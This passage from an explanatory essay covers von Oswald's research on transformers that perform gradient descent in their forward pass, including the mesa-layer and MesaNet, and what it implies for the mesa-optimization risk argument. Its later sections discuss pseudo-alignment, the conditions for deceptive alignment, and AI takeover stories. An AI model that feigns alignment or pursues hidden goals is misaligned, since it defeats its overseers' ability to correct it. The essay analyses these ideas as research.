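$$\Phi_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_ik_i^\top\Big)H_t^{-1}, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

and the layer returns $\Phi_t q_t$. Without the inverse, this would be linear attention. In the earlier memory example, with 5 stored under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0.6, 0.8), plain addition returned 9.2 and 10, and the delta rule 7.4 and 7. With a negligible regularizer, the mesa-layer finds $\Phi$ = (5, 5) and returns 5 and 7, both correct.

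The layer doesn't have to start again at each token. Von Oswald and colleagues show in the MesaNet paper that one can write the solution as an update:

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + (v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top H_t^{-1}$$

This is the delta rule with the step size $\beta$ replaced by the matrix $H_t^{-1}$, which makes it a form of Newton's method.

On the linear dynamical systems, a single mesa-layer outperformed the six-layer linear transformer. In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers then tested mesa-layers on text. They kept softmax attention in the first layer to handle copying and used mesa-layers in the rest. With two layers, these models roughly matched pure softmax transformers at predicting the next token, and with four they came close, though a gap remained on longer contexts.

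Based on results like these, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a sweeping hypothesis in the 2023 version: transformers perform well because their architecture biases them towards mesa-optimization. The language experiments support this only weakly. They show that fitting a linear model to the context helps predict text, but two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a built-in solver might help because the other layers had not learned one. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge in the same version that the results are "not sufficient to make claims" about standard transformers, and that least-squares fitting is unlikely to explain all of them. The 2024 revision makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It explains how in-context learning can arise from next-token prediction in small models on synthetic data, and leaves open why transformers work so well.

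### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was too slow for serious use because it updated a matrix inverse one token at a time, which left modern chips mostly idle during training. It also became numerically unstable with forget gates, which let a layer discount old information. At 400 million parameters, it trained about ten times more slowly. Without forget gates, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 23% higher.

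In MesaNet, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, von Oswald and colleagues solve $H_tx = q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method instead of computing the inverse. The method repeatedly improves a guess for $x$, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Most of the computation in each step goes into multiplying $H_t$ by a vector. This multiplication has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can process many tokens in parallel. With zero solver steps, the layer is gated linear attention.

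The team trained models of up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that mixes information between tokens. These are the scores of the largest models, where higher is better:

| Model | Reasoning over longer context | Recall from context | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
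| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet beat the other recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, though its lead over Gated DeltaNet in reasoning was tiny. It matched the transformer's average perplexity, but the transformer was better at translation from examples and far better at recall. A transformer keeps every earlier token in memory, whereas each MesaNet head must compress the context into fixed-size matrices. With keys of 128 numbers, a head can store at most 128 unrelated items without error.

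MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text, with an advantage that lasted beyond 512 tokens, but the transformer predicted better later on. If standard transformers worked mainly by solving least-squares problems over their context, one would expect the two models to do well at more similar positions. The comparison is inconclusive, since the transformer could combine such a solver with a better memory.

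The mesa-layer's accuracy requires more computation. With $k$ solver steps, the layer needs roughly $k$ times the arithmetic of linear attention when the model is in use, and the main experiments used 30 steps. Stopping each calculation once it was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine with no loss in performance. In most layers, one or two heads needed more steps as the text grew longer, so cutting the steps equally in every head harmed predictions late in the sequence. Generation speed remained competitive with other recurrent models because moving data through memory takes longer than the extra arithmetic. Von Oswald and colleagues still call the added computation the design's biggest shortcoming.

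Other groups build learning into the forward pass without solving the problem exactly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, designed recurrent layers whose memory is a small model, either linear or an MLP, that takes a training step as new tokens arrive. *Test-Time Training Done Right* describes a version that updates on large chunks of the sequence at once, and reports scaling it to video models with 14 billion parameters. In these designs, as in MesaNet, engineers supply the learning rule, and ordinary training determines what each layer uses it to learn.

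## What the findings show about the alignment worry

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, and whether its objective would match the one its developers trained it on.

They define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap does a useful job by keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, since they run no such search after training has optimized them. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does run one, and its mesa-objective is the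 criterion it uses. The term refers to the whole network and doesn't imply a small agent hidden inside it.

One can set out the worry in four steps:

1. Training can produce a model that contains an optimizer.
2. The optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective.
3. That objective can concern outcomes in the world.
4. The model can pursue it competently in situations that training did not cover.

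Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it may navigate as well as before but head for the red objects. They call such a model pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the intended one only on data like the training data.

### Whether the models contain an optimizer

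In an online discussion of von Oswald's first paper, a commenter writing as davidad called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, objected that a program that can take the gradient of any function differs from one that computes a fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of some function. The trained transformers are fixed formulas, and nobody can give them a different loss function to minimize. Nostalgebraist argued that without that ability, the word "optimizer" is meaningless, because every program maximizes some function, even if it is just one defined to be highest when the program does what it does.

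The hand-built linear attention layer multiplies each input by the error itself, so no instruction in the prompt can make it treat an outlier as a step on the absolute error would. For example, with the pairs 1→2 and 2→4 and a starting weight of 0, the gradient step on the squared error is proportional to 2·1 + 4·2 = 10. A step on the absolute error would use only the sign of each error, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. If the second target changes from 4 to 24, the first figure rises to 50 and the second stays at 3.

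Other participants answered from the 2019 definition, under which ordinary gradient descent is an optimizer. The process inside these transformers closely resembles gradient descent. One of them accepted that an optimizer should be retargetable but asked how much retargeting would suffice. A prompt might switch a circuit between three losses, or the switch might require editing one of the network's parameters. Large enough edits create a new circuit, and there may be no sharp cutoff.

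The layer can already be retargeted through its data. A new context creates a new loss with a different minimum, and the same trained weights move the prediction towards that minimum. The value matrix also determines what counts as a target, so further training could make the same circuit predict, for example, the element two steps ahead. This seems enough to call the circuit a learning algorithm, but it falls well short of a general optimizer that could take on any goal.

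The requirement of an explicitly represented objective is harder to meet. A single gradient step uses the prediction errors but never computes the loss or compares two candidate models. The construction for deeper models does iterate, but the steps improve the preconditioned input, and the inner model's weights needn't appear in the activations. Yet if engineers run linear attention in its recurrent form, the outputs are identical and the matrix of fast weights is stored in memory. A definition that depends on such implementation details is difficult to apply to real networks, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves wrote that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

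In the abstract of the first paper, von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizers" for transformers that "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". The trained weights show that a transformer with a single linear layer is a mesa-optimizer in that looser sense. The evidence for deeper models relies more on probes, and in the 2023 workshop talk von Oswald described the probe results on the slide as "cherry picked".

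### Conditions that favour a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues also proposed a simple model of when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different situations, and each needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a model that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself whenever it runs. It has to divide the rest among the situations, so each one receives

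$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each bit of $x$ requires 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, another bit of $x$ adds 1 and subtracts 5. With 500 situations, it subtracts only 0.1. The benefit of letting the model do its own optimization therefore grows as the task becomes more varied.

Von Oswald's sequences are an extreme case, because each has a new matrix and $N$ is practically unlimited. The results therefore fit the prediction, but they test it where it is least in doubt. Text mixes familiar and new material, and the experiments don't show how much must be new for mesa-optimization to arise. The linear dynamical systems are also the kind of artificial, purpose-built setup that Hubinger and colleagues expected would be needed to induce mesa-optimization in the AI systems of 2019.

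*Risks from Learned Optimization* contrasts mesa-optimization, which can arise on any task where it helps, with meta-optimization, in which the task itself is to optimize. The second von Oswald paper comes closer to mesa-optimization than the first. The first trained models on regression prompts, and von Oswald and colleagues say that such training forces in-context learning. The second trained them on next-element prediction, which does not explicitly require learning from examples, so a learning algorithm that appears there is a by-product of solving another problem.

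Architecture also affects which algorithms a network learns. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can only find an algorithm if the partly built versions already help. A linear attention layer is close to a gradient step before any training, so training has little to change. A planner that generates several possible actions, predicts their results and compares them may need many working parts before it brings any benefit. So the fact that transformers easily learn to do regression is weak evidence that they would easily learn to plan.

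### An inner objective that matches the outer one

In the 2023 version of the second paper, von Oswald and colleagues say that the mesa-objective coincides with the base objective. The two have the same form, but the base objective ranks settings of the whole network by their average error over many sequences, while the mesa-objective ranks small linear models by their error on the part of one sequence seen so far.

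The inner and outer objectives can therefore conflict. In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is either 1 or −1. Suppose the true value is 1 and noise turns the pair 1→1 into 1→1.4. The inner model with the lowest error on this context multiplies by 1.4, and its next prediction will probably be too large. A regularizer of strength 0.4, chosen to suit this example, would change the fit to 1.4/(1 + 0.4) = 1. Training can tune the inner objective in this way to improve performance on the outer one. The remaining gap is ordinary overfitting, which is very different from a network having goals of its own.

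The match between the inner and outer objectives also depends heavily on the setup. The researchers chose linear systems with random noise and scored predictions by squared error. In the fully observed case, least squares on the context is then the maximum-likelihood estimate of the hidden matrix, so training strongly favored an inner copy of the outer objective. In the red-door maze, by contrast, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training does not favor the intended objective. Von Oswald's experiments contain no such tie, so they cannot show which objective a model would learn if there were one.

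The regression prompts with spurious pairs come closest to a mismatch. The model had learned to fit every element to its successor, and it kept doing so when half of those successors were unrelated. One could call this a harmless case of pseudo-alignment, since the model kept minimizing an inner objective that suited the training data but not the new data. Von Oswald and colleagues don't describe it that way; they treat it as the reason for poor predictions on the new task.

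The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the red-door agent reaches the wrong target, whereas the transformer still predicts the next element, as it was trained to do. It makes errors because it applies one linear rule to all neighbouring elements. A network without this assumption could do better on the base objective, even on the new prompts, by predicting zero wherever an unrelated input comes next. The failure therefore looks more like a mistaken assumption about the data than a different goal. A single tuned separator token was enough to remove much of the error.

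### Predictions, plans and deception

The inner optimizer in these models fits a linear map that produces a prediction, and the squared error it minimizes doesn't measure what happens after that. Training also couldn't reward the transformer for influencing the data, because a fixed matrix generated each sequence regardless of what the transformer predicted.

In the online discussion, one participant accepted that an optimization process was running but argued that most functions are safe to optimize, and that the danger comes from objectives that grade outputs by their real-world consequences. Another replied that it would be odd to reserve the word "optimizer" for power-seeking agents, since the gradient descent that trains networks would then not qualify. These positions are compatible. According to a further comment, the result counters the doubt that training would ever find an internal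 optimization algorithm, but not the doubt that training favours algorithms aimed at consequences. That seems right, although this particular algorithm was unusually easy to find.

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two stories of how AI might seize power both depend on consequentialist planning, and that the usual arguments for expecting such planning are unconvincing. In one story, a model seeks to maximize reward. In the other, deceptive alignment, it behaves as if it shared the training objective so that it can pursue a different one later. Von Oswald's experiments don't provide a better argument for expecting such planning, because fitting past data by least squares doesn't involve comparing future plans.

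Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model needs an objective that extends across updates to its parameters. It must know that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The small transformers show no sign of meeting any of these conditions. They fit a temporary model to a sequence of numbers and discard it when the sequence ends, and the numbers carry no information about the training process.

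There is more support for competence in new situations. The transformers adapted to matrices absent from their training data, and the seven-layer model made progress on regression prompts after training only on dynamical systems. Hubinger and colleagues had named this as the advantage of a learned optimizer, which can adjust to a new case at once, while a system with fixed rules needs more training. But the competence was narrow. The single-layer model, for instance, did badly on inputs larger than those in its training data.

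A network that had learned to plan would be closer to the original worry. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. The best chess programs of the time had a tree search written by engineers, and a network trained to play well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar. Such a network would choose moves for their consequences, but only their consequences within the game.

Von Oswald's most relevant work on this worry is a 2025 study with Kobayashi and colleagues of agents that navigate a grid. Their probes recovered an agent's subgoal from a transformer trained to predict the agent's moves. A subgoal is an outcome in a world, though a very simple one, so the transformer represented something that the regression models did not. But a transformer can represent where an agent is heading without searching for a way there. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system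 able to reason about optimizers might reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing, and the probes alone can't show whether that happened.

### Misalignment without an inner optimizer

Language models could still be unsafe even if they contained no mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search leads to coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". A system can also have what they call a behavioural objective, roughly the goal an observer would infer from what it does, without running any search.

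An agent that simply turns towards red things would reach the wrong object in many mazes, just like an agent that plans a route there. If a wall blocked the direct path, the planner would go round it, but the other agent might get stuck. An inner optimizer therefore matters more for how flexible and persistent bad behaviour can be than for whether the behaviour occurs.

Hubinger and colleagues also use an analogy with evolution, with some caution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but their brains pursue other things, and some people decide not to have children. The essay *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* accepts that gradient descent, like evolution, can instil values that later turn out to be misaligned. But it argues that genes did this through explicit optimization algorithms in the brain, such as reward circuits, and that there are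 technical reasons not to expect the same in neural networks. On this view, a language model's values should be predictable from its training data.

Von Oswald's work is a counterexample to a broad version of that argument, which says that networks never learn internal optimization algorithms. It hardly affects the narrower claim about values, because the algorithm in the small transformers picks up temporary facts about the current sequence, and there is no sign that it gives the network lasting preferences.

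### What von Oswald has said about it

Von Oswald has presented the work mainly as an explanation of how transformers learn. In the workshop talk, to an audience concerned with alignment, von Oswald hypothesized that next-token prediction leads to a gradient-based mesa-optimizer in the transformer. Von Oswald spoke enthusiastically about repurposing "this nice optimizer" for in-context learning and potentially for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Von Oswald made no claim about risk and told the audience, "We don't really study this in language models". Von Oswald's homepage describes mesa-optimization as "the emergence of optimization algorithms within neural networks", which leaves out the possible conflict of objectives that concerned Hubinger and colleagues.

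The papers are similarly restrained. In the 2023 version of the second paper, von Oswald and colleagues decline to comment on possible risks but offer their results to safety researchers as a toy model. The 2024 revision describes "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs" and calls for more work outside the controlled setting. One sceptic, who wrote the post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, had skimmed the first paper's abstract and thought the paper would explain how GPT learns from a few examples. The abstract limits its claim of a mechanistic understanding to regression problems, but a skimming reader could easily miss that.

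Safety researchers could use a toy model to test methods for finding inner objectives. Nobody can write down the inner objective of a large language model, if it has one, but the inner objective of a single linear attention layer trained on these sequences is known, so researchers could check whether a method recovers it. In another online discussion, a commenter suggested that if people knew how a model builds its internal training set, they might be able to edit that set directly, for example to remove the influence of certain examples. The commenter called this a fanciful story, and it would first require finding such a set in a language model.

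The mesa-layer relates to another idea that Hubinger and colleagues considered in the 2019 paper, which was to build the optimization algorithm into a network by hand so that training would supply only the objective. With a stronger built-in optimizer, training might be less likely to produce another one. MesaNet only partly fits this idea, because its engineers fixed the squared loss as well as the solver. This makes one inner optimizer easy to inspect, but it gives much less control over how the rest of the network uses the result, and the other layers can still learn algorithms that nobody designed.
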